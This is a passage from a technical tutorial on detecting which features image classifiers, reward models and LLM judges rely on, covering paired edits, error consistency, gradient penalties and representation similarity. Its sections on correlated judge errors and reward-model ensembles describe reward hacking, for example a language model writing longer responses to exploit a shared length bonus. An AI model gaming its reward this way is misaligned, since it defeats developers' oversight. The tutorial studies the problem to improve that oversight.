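The target photographs contain the missing combinations, but without target labels IRM can't compare how a feature relates to the label in source and target data. Requiring a representation to have the same distribution in both datasets needs no labels, but it doesn't determine whether the representation uses the bird or the background. In the four-bit example, each of these two features takes its two values with equal probability in both datasets, so a representation containing either one meets the requirement.

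Measuring the background directly would not by itself fix the training problem. Veitch and colleagues prove that, for purely spurious associations, the best counterfactually invariant model also has the lowest worst-case loss across a family of shifts. But their proof requires each background to occur with more than one label, and under complete correlation each background occurs with only one.

### Can the underlying features be recovered?

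If a method could separate the bird from the background without labels, researchers could give each model only one of them, so the models would have to use different features. Unsupervised disentanglement attempts this kind of separation by learning a representation in which each dimension corresponds to one underlying factor.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that disentangled representations cannot be learned without supervision unless there are assumptions about both the models and the data. The theorem covers two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. Another set of independent factors can always produce the same data, and changing one factor in the first set changes every factor in the second, as Locatello explains in the thesis *Enforcing and Discovering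 Structure in Machine Learning* (2021). A representation that is disentangled for one set is therefore entangled for the other.

For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, then so are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. This means no amount of unlabelled data can show which pair generated it.

The target data in the four-bit example have a similar ambiguity. Let T = C XOR S, so T is 1 when the bird and background conflict. C and T are independent fair coins, just as C and S are, and either pair determines the other. Unlabelled target photographs are therefore not enough to determine whether the second factor is S (the background) or T (whether the background conflicts with the bird).

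Source labels help here because T is always 0 on source data and so can't predict the label there. If inputs contained only C and S, these would be the only pair of rules that fit the source labels and have independent outputs on target data. Adding N to the input brings the problem back, because S XOR N also fits the source labels and is independent of S on target data.

Locatello and colleagues found that existing methods produced the properties targeted by their training losses, but that identifying the well-disentangled models seemed to require supervision. A later version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

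The theorem doesn't rule out identifying the factors with a suitable bias, such as ACE's assumption about where the boundaries of human concepts lie. But success then depends on whether that assumption holds, since the data alone aren't enough.

#### Using an auxiliary variable

An auxiliary variable is extra information recorded with each example, such as the country where someone took a photograph. It can resolve the ambiguity if it changes the distributions of the factors in different ways.

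Suppose the two normal factors each have variance 1 in the first country, but variances of 4 and 1 in the second. The two rotated combinations are independent in the first country but have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second, so only the original factors are independent in both.

This works for any number of factors under three assumptions. The data must be the same invertible linear mixture M of the factors in both countries, the factors must be independent within each country, and no two factors' variances may change by the same ratio. If Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the data, and D₁ and D₂ are the diagonal matrices of the factors' variances, then

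$$\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{-1}=M\,D_2D_1^{-1}M^{-1}$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of M, so we can use them to undo the mixture. The order, scale and sign of the factors remain unknown.

Photographs aren't linear mixtures of birds and scenery. A similar argument can handle nonlinear mixtures, but it needs more environments. Suppose n independent factors have normal distributions whose means and variances change between environments, while the same smooth, invertible function turns the factors into data. When we compare how likely one photograph is in two environments, the effect of that function cancels:

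$$\log\frac{p_e(x)}{p_0(x)}=\sum_i\big(a_i^e z_i+b_i^e z_i^2\big)+\text{constant}$$

With 2n + 1 environments, there are 2n such equations. If their coefficients are linearly independent, we can solve for every zᵢ and zᵢ². Now suppose another set of independent normal factors fits all the environments equally well. Each zᵢ and each zᵢ² must then be a weighted sum of the new factors and their squares, plus a constant. If zᵢ involved two of the new factors, or the square of one, then zᵢ² would contain a cross-product or a fourth power, which such a sum cannot contain. So each original factor is a shifted and rescaled version of one new factor.

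Two factors would therefore need five environments. The strictest assumption is that the factors are independent in every environment, because shortcuts arise when factors are dependent. In the Waterbirds-CC source data, each type of bird always appears with the same type of background, so this assumption fails and the argument doesn't apply.

#### Using interventions

A researcher can use interventions to recover features without assuming that the features are independent. Suppose some pairs of photographs differ only in the background, and other pairs differ only in the bird. If the bird and background are each binary, a good representation should have two bits, exactly one of which changes within each pair.

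Both kinds of pair are necessary. When only the background changes, C stays the same and S and T change, so these pairs are consistent with both (C, S) and (C, T). When only the bird changes, C and T change and S stays the same, which rules out (C, T). If the pairs cover all four combinations of bird and background, the only representation left is (C, S), possibly with the order reversed or 0 and 1 swapped.

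Peters and colleagues' method needs similar coverage even when all the variables are already known. For linear models with normally distributed noise, they prove that it can identify all the label's direct causes if, for each input variable, some environment fixes that variable alone at a value other than its usual average. A single additional environment is enough if it rescales the noise in each input variable by an independent random amount. In both cases, the interventions must leave the label's mechanism unchanged.

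Changing only the bird or only the background is difficult outside such models. Photos from a different country usually differ in birds, scenery and cameras at once.

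## Testing which features a model uses from its answers

Researchers can edit a photograph of a bird to change only the bird or only the background. A model's answers to the edited photographs can show which features it uses. Because the test uses only these answers, it needs no access to the model's internals. It also needs no target labels, because whoever edits a photograph knows which bird and background it contains.

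### A grid of edited photographs

A full test of the bird example has five steps:

1. List the features that might matter, including anything that distinguishes target photographs from source photographs.
2. Make photographs with every combination of these features, for instance by pasting each bird onto each background. Include aligned target examples, such as a gull on the sea taken with the new camera.
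3. Record each model's answer to every photograph.
4. For each feature, compare photographs that differ only in that feature, and note whether the answer changes and in which direction.
5. Check whether the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others.

The table shows the target half of the grid, where the domain flag D is 1, for four rules that fit the source labels perfectly. The first rule follows the shape (C), and the second follows the background (S). The third also follows the background but reverses its answer on target data (S XOR D), and the fourth does so when an unrelated speck is on the lens (S XOR N).

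| Shape C | Background S | Speck N | Type | C | S | S XOR D | S XOR N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | aligned | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | aligned | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | conflicting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | conflicting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | conflicting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | conflicting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | aligned | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
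| 1 | 1 | 1 | aligned | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

C and S XOR D give the same answers on all four conflicting rows, so conflicting photographs can't separate a model that recognises birds from one that reverses the background, however many are tested. If the model makes no mistakes, one aligned target photograph is enough to separate them. For a gull on the sea, C gives "waterbird" and S XOR D gives "landbird". The test still needs both types of photograph, because aligned ones can't separate C from S.

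The other half of the grid repeats these combinations with the old camera. Without that half, a researcher would see that S XOR D reverses the background but not that the reversal depends on the camera.

### What averages hide

A common summary of such a grid is the average effect of each feature, which is the share of "waterbird" answers when the feature is 1 minus the share when it is 0.

| Rule | Average effect of C | Average effect of S | Average effect of N | Background edits that change the answer |
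|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| S XOR D | 0 | −1 | 0 | 100% |
| S XOR N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| C AND S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| C OR S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

By its averages, S XOR N seems to use nothing at all. Its use of the background appears only when we change S with N fixed. Without a speck, adding water changes the answer from 0 to 1, and with a speck it changes the answer from 1 to 0. The interaction of S and N is half the difference between these two effects:

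$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(f_{S=1,N=0}-f_{S=0,N=0}\big)-\big(f_{S=1,N=1}-f_{S=0,N=1}\big)\Big]$$

For S XOR N this is 1, and for a rule that follows S alone it is 0.

Paired edits work even if the researcher hasn't thought of N. Editing the background of a photograph leaves the speck in place, so the output of S XOR N changes in every pair. But the researcher has to count the changes in both directions instead of averaging them.

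### A noisy example

Real models make mistakes, so one photograph isn't enough. Suppose a model follows its rule but gives the opposite answer on a random 10% of photographs. A researcher using one aligned target photograph to choose between C and S XOR D would choose wrongly 10% of the time. Using the majority answer on five such photographs would reduce that to 0.9%. The five photographs should show different birds, since edits of one gull could all produce the same mistake.

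Interactions need more data. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 400 target photographs, 100 for each combination of background and speck, with equal numbers of both kinds of bird. The model answers "waterbird" this many times:

| Background | No speck | Speck |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 12 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Water | 91 of 100 | 14 of 100 |

The standard error of a share p among n independent photographs is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two shares is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. These formulas give the following estimates.

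| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of water | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Effect of water without a speck | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Effect of water with a speck | −0.73 | 0.05 |
| Interaction | 0.76 | 0.03 |

The average effect is within one standard error of zero, while the interaction is more than 20 standard errors away from it. So the model uses the background, but how the background affects its answers depends on the speck.

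A researcher who doesn't know about the speck can reach half of this conclusion with a placebo edit. The researcher edits each of 100 photographs twice, once to swap water for land or the reverse, and once to replace the scene with another of the same type. Both edits leave similar traces, such as a seam around the bird. If the answer changes in 81 cases after the real edit and in 19 after the placebo, the difference in rates is 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.06 if we treat the two results as independent. The model therefore responds to the type of background, even though its answers change equally often in each direction.

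This fails if the hidden bit is part of the scenery, such as the grain of the background image. Both edits would then reset N at random and change about half the answers of S XOR N. The researcher could at least tell from the high placebo rate that the model uses something in the scenery.

A negative result sets only an upper limit on how often the answer would change. If no answer changes in 100 randomly chosen pairs, the 95% upper limit is about 3%, and it applies only to photographs like those in the sample.

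### Edits that change more than one feature

Suppose the researcher pastes birds from new-camera photographs onto scenery from old-camera photographs, and the model infers the camera type from the scenery. The edit changes both S and D. If the model computes S XOR D, the two changes cancel and its answer stays the same, so it seems to ignore the background even though it relies on it. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the new scenery hides a duck's webbed feet, a model that uses only the bird may change its answer and seem to use the background.

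Changing D and S separately would expose the cancellation, but only if the researcher has thought of D. If matching photographs get different answers, that is again a sign that a relevant feature is missing from the list. In the 400-photograph example, someone who hadn't recorded the speck would find about 50% "waterbird" answers on both backgrounds, which would be strange for a model with perfect source accuracy. Comparing the water photographs that got different answers might reveal the speck, and the researcher could then add it to the grid. The researcher could also swap large regions between two photographs and narrow down the part that changes the answer, although this can miss features that matter only in combination.

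### Images with conflicting shape and texture

The best-known test of this type compares shape with texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin. The researchers combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures to make 1,280 images in 16 categories, then asked people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs, the standard type of image network at the time) to name the category of each image. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and a ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings chose the shape 81% of the time, so the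 same architecture can learn to rely on either cue.

The shape share can be misleading on its own. A network could ignore shape and permute the texture labels, calling elephant skin "cat", bear fur "clock" and so on. If the conflicting images pair shapes and textures evenly, this network names the right shape on about one in 15 of them and never names the right texture. Its shape share is 100%, although it uses only texture. This is the 16-category version of the opposite predictor. Aligned images that have also gone through style transfer, such as a cat repainted with cat fur, would reveal the problem. The number of right answers, which Geirhos and colleagues report next to the shape share, would also reveal it by being low.

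*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to the ratio. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The paper also objects to counting only the 16 categories when the networks choose among 1,000. With all labels allowed, CNNs recognised the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. People had trouble too, especially with the textures. Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 cleaner images of shapes and textures, on which CNNs averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture. Measuring each cue separately avoids the problem with the ratio, but it can't reveal interactions between cues.

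Style transfer also changes more than one feature. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the transferred textures carry colour and pieces of outline, and fill the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50's preference for texture rises linearly as the textured background fades in from white.

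Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

| Edit | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth away texture | 80% | – | – |
| Shuffle a 3 × 3 grid of patches (global shape) | 83% | – | – |
| Shuffle a 6 × 6 grid of patches (local shape) | 28% | 62% | 76% |

They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, not texture, but their own checks make this comparison less clear. With almost the same settings, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal, whereas shuffling 36 patches left only 18% of the shape signal. Some of the 80% may therefore come from texture that survived the filter. Shuffling also creates new edges where the patches meet, which could lower a network's accuracy whatever cue it uses.

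*3DB* (2021) describes rendering software that produces cleaner pairs, because it can give a 3D model a new surface without changing its shape. When researchers put animal skins on eight objects, a ResNet-18's accuracy on images it had classified correctly fell by 90–95%. This doesn't contradict the 80% that a ResNet-50 retained after smoothing, because a misleading texture can do more harm than a weak one. By the definition of use, these networks use both shape and texture. The researchers disagree about how much each one matters, which depends on the edit.

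### Rewriting text

Text is harder to edit one feature at a time. A reward model scores a language model's responses, usually after training on human preferences, and developers train the language model to get high scores. They may want to know whether the reward model favours, for example, positive sentiment over negative. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative responses isn't enough, because the negative ones may also contain more typos. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) instead have a language model rewrite each response with the opposite sentiment and "change nothing else".

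The rewriter usually changes something else too. Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment but gives 2 points for correct spelling. A negative film review with typos scores 0. The rewriter makes it positive but also corrects the typos, so the score rises to 2 and sentiment seems to be worth 2 points. Reber and colleagues therefore have the rewriter make the new review negative again, and they compare the two rewrites. Both have correct spelling and score 2, so the estimated effect of sentiment is 0.

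This correction provably works under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must be equally likely in both directions, and they must add to the score without interacting with sentiment. The second assumption excludes rules like S XOR N. For example, a reward model might score positive reviews above negative ones when the spelling is correct and below them when it isn't. If half the original reviews have typos, the average effect of sentiment is 0. Rewriting twice compares only texts with correct spelling, so it would detect that the model uses sentiment but overstate the average effect.

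Rewriting twice also checks the rewriter. If the rewriter changed only sentiment, the second rewrite would restore the original scores, but it didn't in a test on a public collection of chatbot responses. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses similar rewrites to train reward models and also describes them as imperfect.

A language model that grades other models' answers, known as a judge, can be tested with the same grid as the bird classifiers. To test whether a judge responds to length, a researcher could write four answers to each question: right and long, right and short, wrong and long, and wrong and short. If longer answers were usually better in the judge's training data, correctness and length conflict in the right-and-short and wrong-and-long answers. Having two judges grade all four answers would show whether they respond to length in the same way, even if their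 overall grades differ.

### Error consistency

Often the only available evidence is a fixed set of questions and two models' answers to them. Researchers can still check whether the models make mistakes on the same questions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, do this by applying Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, to errors. If the models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and err independently, the expected share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong is

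$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If the observed share is c_obs, then error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It is 1 if the models always err together and 0 if they err together as often as would be expected by chance. The table gives the results for the four-bit example at a mix rate of 0.5, where the right answer is the bird's shape.

| Pair | Accuracies | Observed | Expected | κ |
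|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and a copy of S | 50%, 50% | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| S and S XOR D | 50%, 50% | 0% | 50% | −1 |
| S and S XOR N | 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| S and C | 50%, 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The background predictor and its opposite are each right half the time, but they disagree on every photograph. Independent models with the same accuracies would disagree on about half. Disagreement well above chance is therefore evidence that two models' answers depend on each other. This evidence can be strong even when κ is far from −1. If two models that are each right half the time disagree on 70 of 100 photographs, κ is only −0.4, but 70 is four standard errors above the 50 expected from independent models.

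The dependence may instead come from the data rather than from a shared feature. Suppose every target photograph is conflicting and the label is a property unrelated to species or scenery, such as whether the bird is an adult. The shape predictor and the background predictor are then each right half the time and never agree, so κ is −1 even though they use different features.

A κ near 0 doesn't show that two models use different features, because the pair S and S XOR N gets the same score as the pair S and C. Geirhos and colleagues write that zero error consistency implies different strategies. That may be right if a strategy is a complete algorithm, as they define it, but different algorithms can use the same feature. They acknowledge that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies.

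Differences in accuracy limit κ too. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ is always 0 when exactly one model is perfect. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 60%, they must differ in correctness on at least 30% of the questions, so κ can't exceed 0.29. When both models are accurate, κ can't fall far below 0. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and never miss the same question have a κ of −0.11.

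When two models are equally accurate, and one copies the other's result on a share of the questions but otherwise answers independently, κ equals that share. Klein and colleagues use this copying model to plan experiments. For existing data, they estimate the uncertainty in κ by repeatedly drawing questions at random with replacement, recalculating κ each time, and taking the middle 95% of the values. In their simulations, this interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. When they reanalysed published comparisons, the gap between people and networks remained, but many reported differences between networks were not statistically significant.

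That gap was large in the original study. On the shape-and-texture conflict images, the average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and a ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.71 with the ResNet-50. Given this high value, the two networks probably use the same cues, but they could also fail on the same images because those images are hard for any network, for example when style transfer has made the object unrecognisable.

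### Correlated errors among language models

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts error consistency to multiple-choice questions. Ordinary error consistency (κ) counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the models chose different options, and it ignores how confident the models were. The paper's measure, CAPA, replaces the observed overlap with the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. With two options and fully confident answers, CAPA reduces to ordinary error consistency, so S and S XOR N would still score 0.

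Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 difficult questions, both as multiple choice and in a free-answer form that nine judges marked without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

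Shared errors are enough to explain this pattern. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as right when another model gives it, whether or not the two models used the same cues to reach it. Goel and colleagues also note that their results are correlations. Establishing causation would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

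In a separate comparison of 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
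|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on the HuggingFace data and 2 points on Helm. On HuggingFace, a shared base architecture added about 8 points. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same option 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Agreement that close suggests a common origin much more strongly than the averages above do.

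The baseline of random choice probably makes the averages look more striking than they are, because wrong options aren't equally tempting. Suppose that on every Helm question, 70% of wrong answers go to one plausible option and 15% to each of the other two. Two models that err independently of each other would still agree on

$$0.7^2+0.15^2+0.15^2\approx 54\%$$

of their shared errors, not far below the observed 60%. CAPA has the same weakness, since its chance level also spreads the wrong answers evenly. Something in the question must make the tempting option attractive to both models, but it needn't be the same thing. One model might choose it because it repeats a word from the question and another because it is the longest. Rewriting the option to remove the repeated word, and separately to shorten it, would distinguish these cases.

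A second judge can't catch mistakes it shares with the first, whatever causes them. These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

### Reward-model ensembles

Developers can also combine several reward models, hoping that a language model can't exploit the errors of all of them at once. Exploiting such errors to score well without giving a better response is called reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared two kinds of ensemble. Members of the first kind started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. Members of the second kind also had different pretraining seeds. Both kinds did better than single reward models, and varying the pretraining seed helped more.

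Neither ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because in some cases every member made similar errors. Yet reward models trained on the same data also disagreed, and training a language model to score higher on one didn't always raise its score on another. So reward models can disagree on some responses and still share errors that averaging their scores won't remove.

Suppose five reward models each add half a point to a response's score for every extra hundred words, and each score also includes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the five scores reduces the standard deviation of the error to about 0.45 but leaves the length bonus unchanged. A language model trained against the average can still raise its score by writing longer responses.

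*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later ensembles, including some that save computation by giving one shared network several output layers. Ensembles whose members also make small trained adjustments to the shared network (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than those with only separate output layers. This result concerns errors and doesn't establish whether the members use different cues. To find out, developers could lengthen a set of responses without changing their content and score both versions with each member separately. If every member scores the longer versions higher, they all use length, even if they often disagree about which response is better.

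## Testing which features a model uses from its internals

The tests so far use only the photographs given to a model and the answers it returns. Someone who has the model's parameters can also examine how it computes each answer, sometimes without editing any photographs. But many internal measurements detect something close to using a feature, such as storing it, rather than use itself.

### Input gradients

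For each pixel, a network's input gradient measures how quickly the network's score changes with that pixel's value. If one network relies on the bird and another on the scenery, their gradients should be large in different places.

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, turn this idea into a training penalty. They call two models f and g locally independent if the small change to the input that raises g's score most leaves f's score as it was. A small step of size ε along g's gradient changes f's score by about ε∇f·∇g, so this dot product should be zero. They train all the models together and minimise

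$$\sum_i L_{\text{source}}(f_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2(\nabla f_i,\nabla f_j)\big],\qquad \cos(\nabla f,\nabla g)=\frac{\nabla f\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla f\|\,\|\nabla g\|}$$

The squared cosine is 0 if the gradients are orthogonal and 1 if they point in the same or opposite directions. The method averages this value over source examples, so it needs no target data.

Ross and colleagues also interpret the penalty statistically. If we add a little independent random noise to every pixel, the correlation between the resulting changes in the two scores equals the cosine between their gradients. Orthogonal gradients therefore make the two scores respond independently to pixel noise, but not necessarily to birds and backgrounds.

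Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, use a similar penalty, but to defend against adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They compare the gradients of the models' losses using the plain cosine, whose ideal value for two models is −1. At that value, a small change that raises one model's loss lowers the other's. Their five-network ensemble classified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under one adversarial attack, compared with 14.1% for an ordinary ensemble. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.1% to 82.4%. According to *LOTOS* (2024), later work found that the gradients should also change slowly from one input to the next.

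A cosine of −1 is good for this defence, but two models can reach it using the same feature. Suppose two models classify birds only by the blueness of the background, and both are right on all source photographs. As the blueness becomes more extreme, one model becomes more confident and the other less confident, so their gradients are exactly opposite on source data. The squared cosine for this pair is 1, the worst possible score.

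#### One background in two halves

Orthogonal gradients don't guarantee different features either. Suppose one model measures blueness in the left half of each photograph and another measures it in the right half. No pixel affects both scores, so the gradients are orthogonal and the penalty is 0. But the sea or forest in the background fills both halves, so replacing sea with forest changes both models' answers, and the two models agree on every photograph.

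The table compares this pair with some earlier ones at a mix rate of 0.5. It treats each bit as a separate number that can vary slightly, and assumes that any change in behaviour with D or N happens far from the source values.

| Pair | Squared cosine on source data | Disagreement on target data |
|---|---|---|
| S and C | 0 | 50% |
| S and S XOR N | 1 | 50% |
| S and S XOR D | 1 | 100% |
| S from the left half, S from the right half | 0 | 0% |
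| S, and a rule that follows C when D is 0 and S when D is 1 | 0 | 0% |

The gradients distinguish the good pair, S and C, from the pair S and S XOR N, which no score based on the frequencies of target outputs can do. But this advantage can disappear, because the hidden-bit predictor can respond steeply to small changes in N and still fit the labels on source data, where N never changes. If its score is three times as sensitive to N as to S, the squared cosine falls from 1 to 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1. In the last row, the gradients miss the shared background because the second model relies on it only on target data.

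Ross and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the two-halves example. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, so models can have orthogonal gradients and still respond in the same way to the changes that occur in real photographs. They propose comparing only the parts of the gradients that lie along directions in which real data vary. In that example, the blueness of both halves changes together, and the two gradients are identical along that shared direction, so the squared cosine rises to 1.

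The remedy requires knowing those directions. Ross and colleagues suggest estimating them from data, for instance with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs and reconstruct them. But in the source data of the four-bit example, the bird and the background always change together, so the only direction found would combine them, and the corrected penalty would reject the good pair as well. Real source photographs may contain more information, since shades of water and shapes of gull vary within a class. Still, separating bird from background more reliably would require photographs in which they conflict.

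Models that use different features can also have gradients that aren't orthogonal. Suppose one pixel contains only the bird's brightness c, and a pixel at the bird's blurred edge contains c + s, where s is the brightness of the background. A model that recovers s must subtract the first pixel from the second, so its gradient is (−1, 1). A model that uses c has gradient (1, 0), so the squared cosine between the two gradients is 0.5. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) proves a similar result for classifiers based on two independent hidden variables.

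An experiment by Ross and colleagues shows how hard it can be to say what counts as one feature. They trained networks to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Ordinary networks linked high blood urea nitrogen to death but high creatinine to survival, which puzzled clinicians because both are signs of kidney failure. With the gradient penalty, one model linked creatinine to death, and the other main measurements were largely split among different models. Some of these measurements, however, indicate the same failing organ. The penalty raised the AUROC from 0.684 to 0.711 with 1,000 training examples but made no difference with the full dataset of over a million hospital visits.

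#### Comparison with output disagreement

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) tested a gradient penalty on images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, an SVHN house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. On source data, every block predicts the label. Each of the four test sets randomises all but one block, so accuracy above 50% shows that a model uses the remaining block. The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test set.

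| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32 models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty, 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary, only this block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Each model trained with the penalty was typically good on only one of the test sets, which is good evidence that the penalty can produce models with different features without any target data. But the blocks occupy separate parts of the image, which is the easiest case for a method that compares pixels. Teney and colleagues don't guarantee that any of the trained models will be robust. They also warn that with too many models, several may each learn a different part of one robust solution, much like the models that split the background between them.

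The penalty did worse when groups that had developed output-based methods tested it. Pagliardini and colleagues made images that joined an easy digit (0 or 1) to a harder one (7 or 9), and trained two classifiers on them with Teney and colleagues' penalty. With settings that kept source accuracy near 100%, accuracy on the harder digit hardly improved when the easy digit was randomized. Other settings improved it somewhat but lowered source accuracy. D-BAT's second model did well on both measures. Pagliardini and colleagues attribute the penalty's weaker results to the many ways a network's gradients can be orthogonal "while still encoding identical information".

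Lee and colleagues found the same ranking on Waterbirds-CC. Worst-group accuracy was 82.4% for DivDis, 34.8% for an ordinary pair of models, and 33.4% for a pair with the gradient penalty.

Neither comparison is quite fair to the gradient penalty. Both used two models, whereas Teney and colleagues used up to 96, and both used the testers' own implementations. D-BAT and DivDis also had unlabelled target data, and Benoit and colleagues showed how much both methods depend on it. Teney and colleagues later modified their method to need fewer models. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes that version, which uses the squared cosine.

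### Similarity of internal representations

Another approach compares the activations inside two networks, the numbers that their units output for each photograph. One common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Put each network's activations in a matrix, A or B, with one row for each photograph and one column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. Then

$$\text{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\|A^\top B\|^2}{\|A^\top A\|\;\|B^\top B\|}$$

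where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It doesn't depend on the order of the units or the overall scale of the activations. For two networks with one unit each, it is the squared correlation between those units.

Two networks can use different features even if their CKA is 1. Suppose both have one unit for the bird and one for the background, each with the value 1 or −1. One network's last layer uses only the bird unit, and the other's uses only the background unit. Their CKA is 1 because it compares only the units, which are identical, and not the last layers.

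CKA can also be near 0 when two networks use the same feature. Give each network a background unit, which determines its answer, and another unit that the answer ignores. If these unused units are unrelated to each other and to the background, and their values are k times as large as the background unit's, then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{1}{1+k^4}$$

For k = 3, this is about 0.01, although both networks rely only on the background.

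CKA also depends on the choice of photographs. A network with only a bird unit and one with only a background unit have a CKA of 1 on Waterbirds-CC source data, where the units always agree, but 0 on target data with a mix rate of 0.5.

Comparing representations can't show whether DivDis heads use the same feature, because the heads share one feature extractor and their representations are identical either way. Any difference between the heads lies in what each one does with the shared activations.

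### Probes and last-layer retraining

A probe is a small classifier that decodes a feature from a network's activations, but decoding a feature doesn't show that the network uses it.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks from scratch on joined images in which an easy digit and a harder item both predicted the label perfectly. On test images where the two conflicted, the networks' worst-group accuracy on the harder item was 0%. The researchers then trained a probe on the final convolutional layer, using separate images that paired the easy and harder items evenly. The probe decoded the harder item well when it was a 7 or 9, or a piece of clothing. It did less well when the harder item was a car or truck, where the two items differed most in complexity.

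A new last layer may be enough to correct a network that represents the bird but predicts from the background. Kirichenko and colleagues keep the rest of the network fixed and train a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of every combination of label and shortcut. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on the ordinary Waterbirds dataset, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on portraits labelled by hair colour.

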